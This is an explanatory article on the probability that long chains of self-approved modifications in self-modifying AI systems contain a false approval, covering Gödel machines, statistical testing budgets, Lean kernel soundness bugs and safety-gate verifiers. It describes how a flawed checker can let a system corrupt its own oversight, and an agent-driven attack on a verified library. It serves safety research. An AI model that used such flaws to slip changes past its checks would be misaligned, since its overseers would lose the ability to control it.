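# Independent or shared checker failure in long chains of self-approved modifications

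## What is a chain of self-approved modifications, and how can its checker fail?

A self-modifying program can change its own code while it runs. In some designs, it can adopt a change only after a checker within the same system approves it, for instance by verifying a proof about the change. Over time, the program builds up a chain of these self-approved modifications, and every proposal after the first comes from a system that earlier approvals have altered.

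A checker is software, so it can have bugs that lead it to approve a bad change. The risk over a thousand or a million changes depends on how these mistakes are related. If each approval has an independent chance of error, and that chance never shrinks, a long enough chain will almost certainly contain a mistake. If mistakes can come only from one hidden flaw shared by all the approvals, the risk never exceeds the chance that the checker has that flaw, however long the chain is.

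### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind, from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), is a program that may rewrite all of its own software, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite will be beneficial. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas can refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but the design is useful here because it specifies what an approval would have to establish.

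The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for success (typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life). Because the axioms cover the machine's own code, the machine can prove theorems about itself, including its proof searcher.

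A step of the chain begins with a proposal. The searcher writes a candidate program, which Schmidhuber names *switchprog*, together with a proof. The proof has to end in what he terms a target theorem, which has the form

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep running the present code at time t),

where u is the utility function. Keeping the present code includes letting it go on searching, so the theorem compares the candidate with every rewrite that the search might turn up later. It does not require exact values of u. To show that a certain change doubles the speed of a subroutine, and that the change costs almost nothing to install, may be enough to settle which side is larger.

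In the check step, an instruction named check() tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem and whether enough time remains before t. If both conditions hold, it sets a bit that no other instruction can set and transfers control to the candidate. In the adoption step, the candidate may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few areas reserved for the hardware. Whatever program is then in memory makes the next proposal.

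No one can supply a proof of this kind for most learning systems, because their performance can only be measured with noise. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a statistical test. The procedure proposes a candidate, freezes it along with the current system and the scoring rule, sets aside a small allowance for error, and only then collects fresh data. It adopts the candidate if the evidence of improvement is strong enough for that allowance, and otherwise keeps the current system. The next candidate is developed from whichever system is in place. The paper demonstrates a chain about as short as possible on image classification, in which the procedure adopted one trained model and then rejected a second that had been trained onward from the first.

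### Why checking is easier than finding

This arrangement is useful only if judging a proposal is easier than producing it, which is usually true for proofs. Searching through all proofs in order of size takes time exponential in the length of the proof sought, and the search may never end, because some true statements have no proof from the given axioms. But a finished proof is, in the simplest case, a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a checker only has to check each line in order.

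On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts its length at 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. No human can check a proof that long. It is written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program that checks proofs written in a formal language). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof one day after the announcement.

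Every proof in Lean must pass a final check by the kernel, a small core of the system. The idea goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson's history *50 years of proof assistants* describes how LCF's kernel reserved a data type for theorems, so that a program could obtain a theorem only by applying inference rules to axioms or existing theorems. The Gödel machine uses the same approach. Its searcher can alter a proof only through six instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem.

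The code around a kernel does not need to be trusted. Lean users write elaborate programs that search for proofs, and *Trust*, a guide to what a Lean user has to rely on, explains that these programs can be arbitrarily complicated or faulty because they must still produce a proof in the kernel's language. This is attractive for a self-modifying system because proposals can come from a careless or even hostile source, and the guarantee still depends on one small piece of code. But an error in that code undermines all the approvals at once.

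### What a proof of False does

An error of this sort, which lets the checker accept an invalid proof, is a soundness bug. In the extreme case, the checker accepts a proof of False, which is a contradiction. In standard logic, every statement can be proved from a contradiction, even statements unrelated to it. Suppose the checker has accepted both P and not-P, and let Q be any statement. From P it follows that "P or Q" holds. But not-P rules out P, so Q must hold.

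If a Gödel machine's axioms are inconsistent, they can prove the target theorem for any candidate, including a program that erases the machine's memory. Approval alone then no longer distinguishes good changes from bad ones, so Schmidhuber's optimality theorem explicitly requires consistent axioms. Individual approvals may still be correct, because a proof searcher that never finds the contradiction will keep producing valid proofs of true statements. The flaw may therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

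Lean's developers repaired a bug of this kind in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of False, "or any other theorem". According to the developers' account, parts of which skybrian reproduces in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a small proof of False. The kernel had failed to check one argument in one kind of data-type definition, so it could accept an ill-formed expression there.

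Lean's underlying logic was not at fault there. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) distinguishes soundness failures in the theory, where the rules themselves permit a contradiction, from failures in the implementation, where the code departs from sound rules. He explains that ordinary testing does poorly against both because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, and so wrote no tests.

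### Failures that are not soundness bugs

A chain can go wrong even when its checker works perfectly, if the requirement being checked is the wrong one. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The kernel checks only validity. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof passes Lean, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question. With the Riemann proof, the verifiers first confirmed that the theorem in the files was the right one.

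A requirement can also be right but too narrow. Gopinathan's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library with a Lean proof that decompression exactly reverses compression. He had a Claude agent run more than 105 million test inputs through the library. The proof was correct about everything it covered, and the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. But the agent did find a memory fault in the Lean runtime underneath, and a way to disable the archive parser, which no one had verified.

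For a self-modifying system, the corresponding mistake is a bad utility function. Schmidhuber considers the worry that the machine might switch to a bogus utility function with huge rewards, and replies that it can do so only if the switch is provably useful under its present function. This protects the present function from being replaced by a worse one, but neither this protection nor a better kernel helps if the present function was badly chosen.

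The opposite failure is to reject a change that would have been good. No checker of this type can avoid it entirely. A Gödel machine must reject every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because time and memory run out. Users of proof checkers accept this readily. Rute (2025), discussing a proposed tool for comparing Lean theorems with their intended statements, would tolerate a few false negatives "but no false positives". False rejections are easier to tolerate because they leave the system unchanged, so it loses the improvement but keeps whatever guarantee it had. However, a checker that rejects everything avoids all false approvals but allows no improvements, which is why Wu and colleagues insist on measuring how many good changes get through as well as how many bad ones.

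Rejecting a repair does leave the old fault in place, so an unsafe system stays unsafe. But the rejection adds no new fault, and a long run of rejections does not make the system progressively worse, as a run of bad adoptions can. Whether risk builds up along a chain therefore depends on false approvals, in which the checker accepts a modification that does not meet the stated requirement.

### Why one false approval may be enough

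A mathematician who finds a false theorem in a library can delete it and recheck whatever depended on it, but a self-modifying system may have lost the means to do so. Schmidhuber argues that later self-changes will not be destructive because the machine carries out a change only if it is provably useful with all later changes taken into account. Each proof therefore covers the whole future of the chain, and if one is invalid, every later step loses that protection.

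Suppose the checker wrongly approves a candidate that adds a false axiom or replaces check() with a routine that accepts anything. The altered routine then judges later proposals, and its approvals are only as reliable as the routine itself. It is also the component that would have had to detect the damage. The harm may be small at first, but it can go uncorrected because nothing left in the system compares the new standard with the old one.

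Wu and colleagues guard against this by placing the scoring code, the test data, the statistical test and the record of used error allowance in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. Changing that layer requires a separate argument. A false approval then leaves the checker intact, but it can still do lasting harm. Each new candidate only has to beat the current system, so a harmful adoption lowers the standard the next one must meet. Engineers can often restore a saved copy, but they can't recover the resources already used or the opportunities that a different path would have offered.

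Some false approvals will only let in useless changes, but any one of them might corrupt the checker. The natural quantity to calculate is therefore the probability that a chain of n approvals contains at least one false approval, which requires knowing how the approvals depend on each other.

### Independence, with and without knowledge of the coin

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Equivalently, the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities:

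P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

They are conditionally independent given some fact C if the same rule holds once C is known:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

where the bar reads "given". Events can satisfy the second equation and fail the first.

For example, a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. The tosses are independent given the coin, meaning that anyone who knew which coin it was would learn nothing about the second toss from the first. With the heads-heavy coin, the chance of heads is 0.9 on each toss, whatever came before.

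If we don't know which coin we have, the tosses are not independent. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is 0.5. If the first toss comes up heads, the probability that we have the heads-heavy coin rises to 0.9, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of two heads in a row is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the tosses were independent. The tosses are linked only because both use the same unknown coin, not because the first affects the second.

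In the independent-trial model, each approval has its own probability of being false, whatever happened at the others. In the shared-flaw model, the checker may have a hidden flaw that affects all its approvals, much as a coin's hidden bias affects every toss. If it has no such flaw, none of its approvals is false. A temporary hardware fault or an unlucky sample in a statistical test seems to fit the independent-trial model. A missing check in a kernel seems to fit the shared-flaw model, because the same faulty code is used for every approval until somebody repairs it.

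## When does risk grow with every approval?

Suppose that every approval in the independent-trial model has the same probability p of being false. The probability that all n approvals are correct is then the product of n factors of 1 − p, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case the chain contains at least one false approval, so

P(at least one false approval) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of (1 − p)^n is then close to −np, which gives a simpler expression:

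P(at least one false approval) ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The risk therefore depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of false approvals in the chain. For p = 10^-4, or one false approval in 10,000, the risk grows as follows.

| Approvals (n) | Expected false approvals (np) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

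At first, risk grows almost in proportion to the number of approvals. The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 0.69/p approvals, or about 6,900 here. Dividing p by ten multiplies that number by ten, so a smaller constant p delays failure but doesn't prevent it.

The value of p depends on the proposals as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker accepts one in 1,000 bad proposals and half of the good ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, then 10,000 proposals produce about one false approval and 4,500 correct ones, so p is about 0.02%. If half are bad, the same checker produces about five false approvals and 2,500 correct ones, so p is about 0.2%.

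### A billion self-modifications

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this arithmetic on the online forum LessWrong to argue for proof-based self-modification. He argued that over a billion changes, any conditionally independent probability of failure at each step adds up to about 1. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a June 2013 LessWrong post introducing a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, states the resulting aim that no significant part of the total risk of catastrophe should arise separately at each modification.

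"Any" is a slight exaggeration. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure per step gives a 63% risk over a billion steps, but a one-in-a-trillion chance gives only 0.1%. The post proposes mathematical proof as a way to get a per-step probability that low and to know it is that low. A proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, a longer chain of proofs adds no significant risk of its own. The post also notes that self-modification starts inside a computer chip, where the same instruction almost always gives the same result. It recommends something like proof only for certain kinds of modification at some stages of development, and it doesn't promise perfect safety.

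One objection is that errors don't have to last. If the original designers miss a problem, the fourth or the tenth version of the system may solve it. A small extension of the model shows how much this could help. Suppose that after each approval there is a probability r* that someone repairs the checker, and that a repaired checker makes no more errors. The probability of a false approval before the repair is then

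p / (p + r* − p·r*),

however long the chain becomes. With p = 10^-4 and r* = 10^-3, this is about 9%. The objection is therefore right that a small error rate doesn't lead to near-certain failure if repair is likely enough. A repair does not undo earlier false approvals, though.

The answer to the objection concerns who makes the repair. In a self-modifying system, a repair is one more proposal, and the existing checker has to judge it. If the bug is in the part that judges changes, the system may never label it as a bug. It may even label sound code as faulty and replace it with something worse. Engineers outside the system could still notice the problem, because they can judge it by a standard that the bug has not affected. Without them, r* could be close to zero for exactly the errors that do the most damage. (Another reply is that approvals made by the same faulty code can't be independent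 in the first place, which leads to the shared-flaw model.)

### Risks with a finite sum

The error probability may also change along the chain. If the kth approval is false with probability p_k, and the approvals are still independent, the risk becomes

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3)…

If the sum of the p_k is infinite, the risk of at least one false approval approaches 1 as the chain grows. If the sum is finite and no single p_k equals 1, there is a positive chance that the chain never contains a false approval. For example, if the p_k are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, their sum is 0.0111… and the risk over an infinite chain is about 1.1%.

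A chain can be certain to fail eventually even if the probability of failure at each approval shrinks towards zero. If p_k = 0.01/k, for example, the sum of the probabilities grows without limit, so the chain must fail in the end. But the sum grows so slowly that the risk is only 13% after a million approvals and reaches 50% only after roughly 10^30. For any chain that a real system could complete, the size of the sum up to n therefore matters more than its limit.

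If the same code judges the same kinds of proposals in the same way, the probability p that the checker fails at a given step stays the same. It could fall if people outside the system improved the checker, or if the checker spent more time or required more evidence at each step.

A finite sum limits the risk even when the approvals are not independent. Let F_k be the event that the kth approval is false. The union bound says that

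P(F_1 or F_2 or F_3 or …) ≤ P(F_1) + P(F_2) + P(F_3) + …

This bound holds because the number of false approvals in a chain is at least 1 whenever any occur, so the probability of at least one can't exceed the average number. That average equals the sum on the right, because averages add whether or not the events influence each other.

For 1,000 approvals, each with probability p = 10^-4 of being false, the union bound on the risk of at least one false approval is 10%. If the approvals are independent, the risk is 9.5%. If they are either all false or all correct, it is only 0.01%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for this p and chain length. Even if the per-step probabilities sum to infinity, the risk need not grow, because when all approvals fail together, the sum increases with every step while the risk stays at p.

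### An error budget for the whole chain

Wu and colleagues use the union bound to control the risk in their statistical version of the Gödel machine (SGM). The designers first choose a limit δ on the risk over the system's whole life, for instance 5%. The kth test may then use up

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the allowance is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances sum to δ times [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …]. Everything after the first 1 cancels, so the total over infinitely many tests is exactly δ. A failed test also uses up its allowance. Otherwise the system could keep retesting a useless candidate until it passed by chance.

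Theorem 1 of the paper states that the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. It requires that, given everything that happened before the kth test, a candidate that brings no improvement passes with probability at most α_k. Averaging this condition over all possible histories shows that the kth test causes a false adoption with probability at most the average of α_k. By the union bound, the probability of any false adoption is at most the sum of these averages, which can't exceed δ. The tests are dependent because earlier results influence which candidates the system proposes later, but the proof doesn't require independence.

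A smaller allowance calls for more evidence, although the cost grows slowly. For one standard test on scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

observations, where μ is the true improvement and β is the accepted chance of missing it. With μ = 0.1, β = 10% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 2,400 observations for the first test, 6,300 for the thousandth and 9,900 for the millionth. The size of the improvement matters far more. An improvement of 0.01 requires a hundred times as many observations as one of 0.1, which could become a serious cost once a system has already made its easy gains.

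In their main controlled experiment, the researchers used a task small enough that they could know the true effect of every change. The system approximated integrals with Simpson's rule, a standard numerical method, and each modification changed how finely it divided the interval. Its score was the share of 36 integrals it approximated to within a set tolerance. The researchers ran 2,000 chains of 40 rounds for each adoption rule. The results below are for a tolerance of 10^-3.

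| Rule for adopting a change | Chains with at least one false adoption | Average final score | Paired comparisons per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening on eight samples | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at a fixed 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with SGM's budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Zero failures in 2,000 chains is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.19%. Confirmation clearly prevented errors here, but the shrinking budget did no better than a fixed level. At a tolerance of 10^-4, even quick screening made no errors.

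Putting a test's stated error level into the formula can greatly overstate the risk. If every candidate were useless and passed with a probability of exactly 5%, the fixed level, then 87% of the chains (1 − 0.95^40) would contain a false adoption. In a second set of experiments, with simulated changes that could be helpful, useless or harmful, the actual share was between 3.35% and 3.95%. The 5% is only an upper limit, and it applies only to candidates that bring no improvement.

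SGM's budget lowered the figure to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Nearly all of the difference came from useless changes, since at most one chain in 2,000 adopted a harmful change under the fixed level. In one setting, the extra caution also meant that SGM adopted fewer useful changes per chain (5.03, compared with 5.36 under the fixed level) and needed more data to do so.

The theorem assumes that the protected layer carries out its declared rules correctly. A bug there could invalidate every test at once, and δ does not include that risk. If the layer has such a bug with probability q, the total risk is at most δ + q by the union bound. Once δ is well below q, lowering δ further barely reduces this bound.

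The theorem also concerns average scores, and Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit rare catastrophic losses. A change can raise the average while making a disaster slightly more likely. This supports the claim in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that statistical testing is unsuitable for modifications that could cause catastrophic failure, such as changes to the code that interprets the system's goals.

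### Can risk stay bounded while improvement continues?

A checker that grows stricter with every test may eventually stop approving anything. Suppose the evidence from a single test can never favor a real improvement over a useless change by more than a factor M. A real improvement then passes the kth test with probability at most M × α_k. These probabilities add up to at most M × δ, so the expected number of improvements is finite even over an infinite chain. Wu and colleagues prove a result of this kind and note that a system can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence as it goes.

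Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, turns this tension into a pair of conditions. Let f_n be the probability that the checker accepts the nth modification if it is unsafe, and t_n the probability that it accepts the nth modification if it is safe. Safe self-improvement then requires that

- f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + … is finite (bounded risk), and
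- t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + … is infinite (unbounded useful change).

The first condition can still allow substantial risk. Scrivens's main numerical example allows the f_n to add up to 1 over a million steps. If every proposal were unsafe and the errors were independent, the chance of never accepting one would be only 37%.

The paper's impossibility result is about classifiers, which are checkers that reduce each modification to a set of measured features and accept it if the features look safe. It assumes that safe and unsafe modifications overlap, so that any set of feature values that safe modifications can produce with positive probability can also come from unsafe ones. Under this assumption, a standard inequality gives

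t_n ≤ C × f_n^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A classifier that accepts fewer unsafe changes must therefore accept fewer safe ones too. If f_n falls like 1/n² and β is 2/3, for example, t_n has to fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), and the sum of those terms is finite. The first condition then rules out the second. The same happens whenever f_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^s for some s greater than 1, provided that the features don't separate the two groups too sharply.

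The result has an exception. If f_n falls more slowly, for instance like 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite, and the best possible classifier may satisfy both conditions. But Scrivens also calculates the most any classifier can achieve in a chain of fixed length. In the example, the features of the two groups follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the f_n add up to 1. The best classifier accepts about 33 of 10,000 safe modifications, and only about 87 of a million.

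To escape this limit, Scrivens proposes a checker based on a geometric proof. If a controller always keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d, then any change smaller than m/L keeps the robot clear of the obstacles. The checker accepts a modification only if it lies within this radius of a controller already known to be safe. So f_n is zero at every step, and t_n can stay the same forever.

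Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), compares the two approaches on a controller with 240 parameters. All 18 classifier setups failed the two conditions. One kept accepting about 37% of unsafe changes, and another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. The proof-based checker accepted all 500 proposals without an error.

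However, those 500 proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. When the proof-based checker was given changes as large as the classifiers', it accepted none of them. The impossibility result's main assumption, overlap, rules out any region that contains safe modifications and no unsafe ones. The region inside the radius is such a region, so the result does not apply to this checker. A classifier that saw all the parameters and accepted only points within that radius would also have zero error. The proof's contribution is to establish that the region is safe before anyone tests it.

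A system with a small safe region may still make larger improvements overall. After using up one region, it can measure the margin again at its new position and draw another. Using ten regions in a row, a simulated robot arm moved about 17 times as far from its starting parameters as the first region alone would have allowed. Some of the work and some of the risk then shift to the repeated measurements.

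### What a zero error rate assumes

The false acceptance rate in this result is zero by definition, because Scrivens calls a checker sound if every modification it accepts is safe. The definition doesn't establish that a particular program is sound. For the geometric checker to be sound, the safety margin m must be correct, L must be large enough, and the test scenarios must cover the situations the controller will meet. The code that measures the distance and compares it with m/L must also match the proof.

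An experiment in the companion paper shows what can happen when this fails. The researcher added obstacles to the robot arm's workspace and ran ten regions in a row, estimating L from samples and multiplying it by a safety factor. Of five runs with different random seeds, four had no false acceptances, and one had six in 400 checks. If the six errors had been independent and equally likely to fall in any of the five runs, the chance of all six landing in the same run would have been 1 in 3,125. A common cause is much more plausible, such as a value of L that was too low for part of that run.

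Another experiment applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and defined "safe" as passing a set of adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, the model passed every check. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model did not meet the safety requirement. The geometric checker accepted about three quarters of the training steps in both cases. Because its rule was based on distance, it could not detect that the ten-prompt test was too easy.

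Scrivens acknowledges that the zero is conditional when L is only an estimate, but argues that a bad estimate is an engineering problem that better mathematics can solve, while no amount of engineering can remove the overlap that limits a classifier. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens derives L mathematically and calls the resulting zero unconditional. This removes the sampling error, but the derivation or the program that uses it may contain a mistake, and f_n includes neither possibility. The zero holds only if the checker works correctly, much as the claim that proofs add no risk at each step holds only if their axioms are true.

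### Where separate trials are realistic

The independent-trial model fits tests on fresh random data fairly well. A useless candidate may pass because its sample happened to make it look good, and the same error can happen again with the new sample drawn for the next candidate. If the system could choose candidates after seeing the data, though, several bad changes might pass because of one lucky sample.

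Drawing a fresh sample for each test makes only the sampling errors independent. In the image-classification demonstration by Wu and colleagues, each of the two tests drew 25,000 comparisons at random from the same pool of 49,968 images. An unlucky draw in the first test had no effect on the second. But if the pool contained many wrong labels, or too few images of some kind, both tests would be off in the same direction, and drawing more comparisons from the pool would not correct this.

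Random hardware faults are the other natural case. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and turn a rejection into an approval, and the next check will usually run normally. If this happened once in a billion checks, a chain of a billion approvals would have about a 63% risk of at least one wrong approval. Suppose the system instead runs every check twice and accepts only when both runs approve. If the faults are independent, the chance that both runs go wrong is one in 10^18, and the risk over the whole chain falls to about one in a billion. This works only for temporary faults, because a chip with a permanent defect can give the same wrong answer both times.

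## What changes if all approvals share one hidden flaw?

One reply on LessWrong to Yudkowsky's argument about a billion self-modifications was that flawed self-modifications "cannot be logically independent", because the code that judges the changes either has a flaw, which will spoil some fraction of them, or has none. The reply allowed for one exception, a system that might deliberately accept a tiny new chance of error at every change because a stricter check would use too much computing power.

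*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* relies on much the same idea when it claims that proofs are as strong as their axioms, since a false axiom was already false before the first proof. Yudkowsky therefore applies the independent-trial model to statistical testing and the shared-flaw model to proof.

In practice, the difference between statistical testing and proof checking is less sharp. The error budget of Wu and colleagues limits the total risk from statistical testing too, and stray particles can give a proof checker a new chance of error at each step. The claim about axioms also leaves out the program that checks the proofs. A bug in that program acts much like a false axiom, since it is there from the start and can affect any later approval. The relevant probability is that of a flaw in either the axioms or the program.

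### A risk with a ceiling

Suppose that the checker has a hidden flaw with probability q. If it does, each approval sets off the flaw with probability r, the trigger rate, independently of the other approvals. The chance that a flawed checker gets all n approvals right is then (1 − r)^n. A checker without the flaw makes no false approvals, so

P(at least one false approval) = q[1 − (1 − r)^n].

The part in brackets is the independent-trial formula with r in place of p. It can approach 1 but never exceed it, so the total risk never exceeds q.

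With q = 0.1 and r = 10^-3, the probability that any particular approval is false is qr = 10^-4. This is the value of p used earlier for independent trials, so the two models are easy to compare.

| Approvals (n) | Risk with independent trials | Risk with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10% |

For short chains, both models give a risk of about nqr. Their estimates diverge once the chain is long enough that a flawed checker would probably have made a mistake. After about 690 approvals, the shared-flaw risk reaches half its ceiling.

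Unlike the rest of the formula, the ceiling holds even if the approvals are not independent given the flaw, and even if r changes from one approval to the next. A search that steers proposals towards the flaw raises r, but only brings the risk closer to q, because there is nothing for the search to find if the checker has no flaw. However, q has to cover every flaw that the chain's proposals could ever reach, and it applies to only one version of the checker.

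Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same formula to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. They write the probability of n flights without a failure as

p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)^n,

where p_nf is the probability that the software has no faults (1 − q in the notation used here) and p_F|f is the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight (r). The first term is the same for ten flights or a billion.

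The probability of a flaw, q, describes what people know about a checker, since any particular checker either has a flaw or doesn't. Rushby and his co-authors suggest that this probability could be made concrete by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met the same assurance objectives might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives target. On this reading, q = 0.1 means that about ten of 100 checkers built and reviewed in the same way would have a flaw.

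### The same number of errors, in fewer chains

Both models give the same average number of false approvals. With independent trials, it is np. With a shared flaw, a flawed checker makes nr false approvals on average and a flawless one makes none, so the overall average is q × nr, which is again np. For 10,000 approvals, both averages are 1, but with a shared flaw, all the false approvals come from flawed checkers.

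| False approvals among 10,000 | Independent trials | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 90.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 62.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 9.7% |

If a single false approval can ruin the system, the shared flaw is clearly the better of the two, with a 10% risk instead of 63%. If the system could survive four false approvals but not five, the shared flaw would be about 26 times as dangerous. (These counts assume that a false approval leaves the checker as it was. If the first one corrupts the checker, the later ones could be far more frequent.)

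The difference also matters when many systems use the same checker. Suppose that 100 organizations each run a chain of 10,000 approvals with the same checker version. If errors are independent, about 63 will have at least one false approval. With a shared flaw, there is a 90% chance that none will and a 10% chance that almost all will. An organization that planned to recover by copying a healthy system from another would then need to do so only when almost no healthy systems were left.

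### A low error rate or a good chance of no flaw

Software engineers have argued over a similar choice for decades. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) distinguish between estimating a program's failure rate from realistic testing (the "statistical" position) and looking for evidence that the program has no faults (the "perfectionist" position). They compare the two for three safety-critical systems with very different workloads. The table uses those workloads to show the highest failure probability per use that gives a 90% chance of no failure over the whole period.

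| System | Uses over the period | Highest acceptable failure probability per use |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system of a nuclear plant, 30 years | 60 | 1.8 × 10^-3 |
| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | 2.9 × 10^-8 |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | 3.5 × 10^-11 |

A 90% chance that the software has no faults gives at least the same assurance in all three cases. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives an example with almost the same numbers as the comparison above. To be 90% sure of no accident in 10,000 uses, an assessor needs either a failure probability of 10^-5 or less per use, or a 90% chance that the software is free of faults. For Yudkowsky's billion self-modifications, the failure probability would have to be about 10^-10 per modification.

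Testing can rarely establish rates this low, so an argument that faults are absent may be the only one available for a very long chain, but that argument also needs evidence. Bertolino and Strigini consider a probability of perfection above 90% plausible in only a few situations. One is a very simple program, with few lines and branches, that people have checked with great effort. Another is a narrow claim about particular kinds of failure, backed by a formal proof. A small proof kernel is closer to these cases than an ordinary application is, although its job is much harder than their example of comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. They also point out that a proof covers the program as an abstract object, and the computer running it may behave differently.

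A bound on q has another advantage for a self-modifying system. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, while a claim of fault-freeness remains valid in any new setting with the same range of inputs and the same required responses. A system's proposals will probably change as it improves, so an estimate of r from its first thousand proposals may be of little use for predicting r over the next million. The ceiling still holds as long as q already covered the new kinds of proposal.

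### When the error rate itself is unknown

The shared-flaw model allows only two error rates, 0 and r. A more general model treats the checker's error rate as an unknown quantity P and assumes that the approvals are independent once P is known. The probability that all n approvals are correct is then E[(1 − P)^n], the average of (1 − P)^n over the possible values of P.

This average is never lower than the figure we would get by putting the average error rate into the independent-trial formula:

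E[(1 − P)^n] ≥ (1 − E[P])^n.

This is because the curve of (1 − x)^n is convex between 0 and 1, which means a straight line joining two of its points never passes below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average. For example, suppose P is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, so it averages 1%. The chance that 100 approvals are all correct is then 57%, compared with 37% for a checker known to have an error rate of exactly 1%.

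Knowing less about a checker doesn't make it safer. The comparison keeps the average error rate fixed, but someone who knows less may have good reason to assume a higher average.

Assessors often describe an unknown probability with a beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), with a and b positive. The chance that all n approvals are correct then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−a) once n is large. With a = 1 and b = 9,999, the average error rate is again 10^-4, and that chance is exactly 9,999/(9,999 + n). The risk of at least one false approval is 9.1% after 1,000 approvals, 50% after 10,000 and 91% after 100,000. The risk grows more slowly than it would for a known p of 10^-4, but it still approaches 100%.

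The risk levels off below 100% only if P has a positive probability of being exactly zero. As n grows, (1 − P)^n approaches zero for every positive P but stays at 1 when P = 0, so its average approaches the probability that P = 0. In the shared-flaw model, that probability is 1 − q.

The choice of distribution can thus decide the long-run answer before anyone examines the checker. A beta distribution gives no probability to an error rate of exactly zero, so anyone who uses one assumes that the checker has a flaw. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) require an assessor to state only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges, and they calculate the worst forecast that fits those statements. If the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults, and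 no failures have occurred, the worst forecast for a very long future falls to the lowest probability of having no faults that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs and the observed record.

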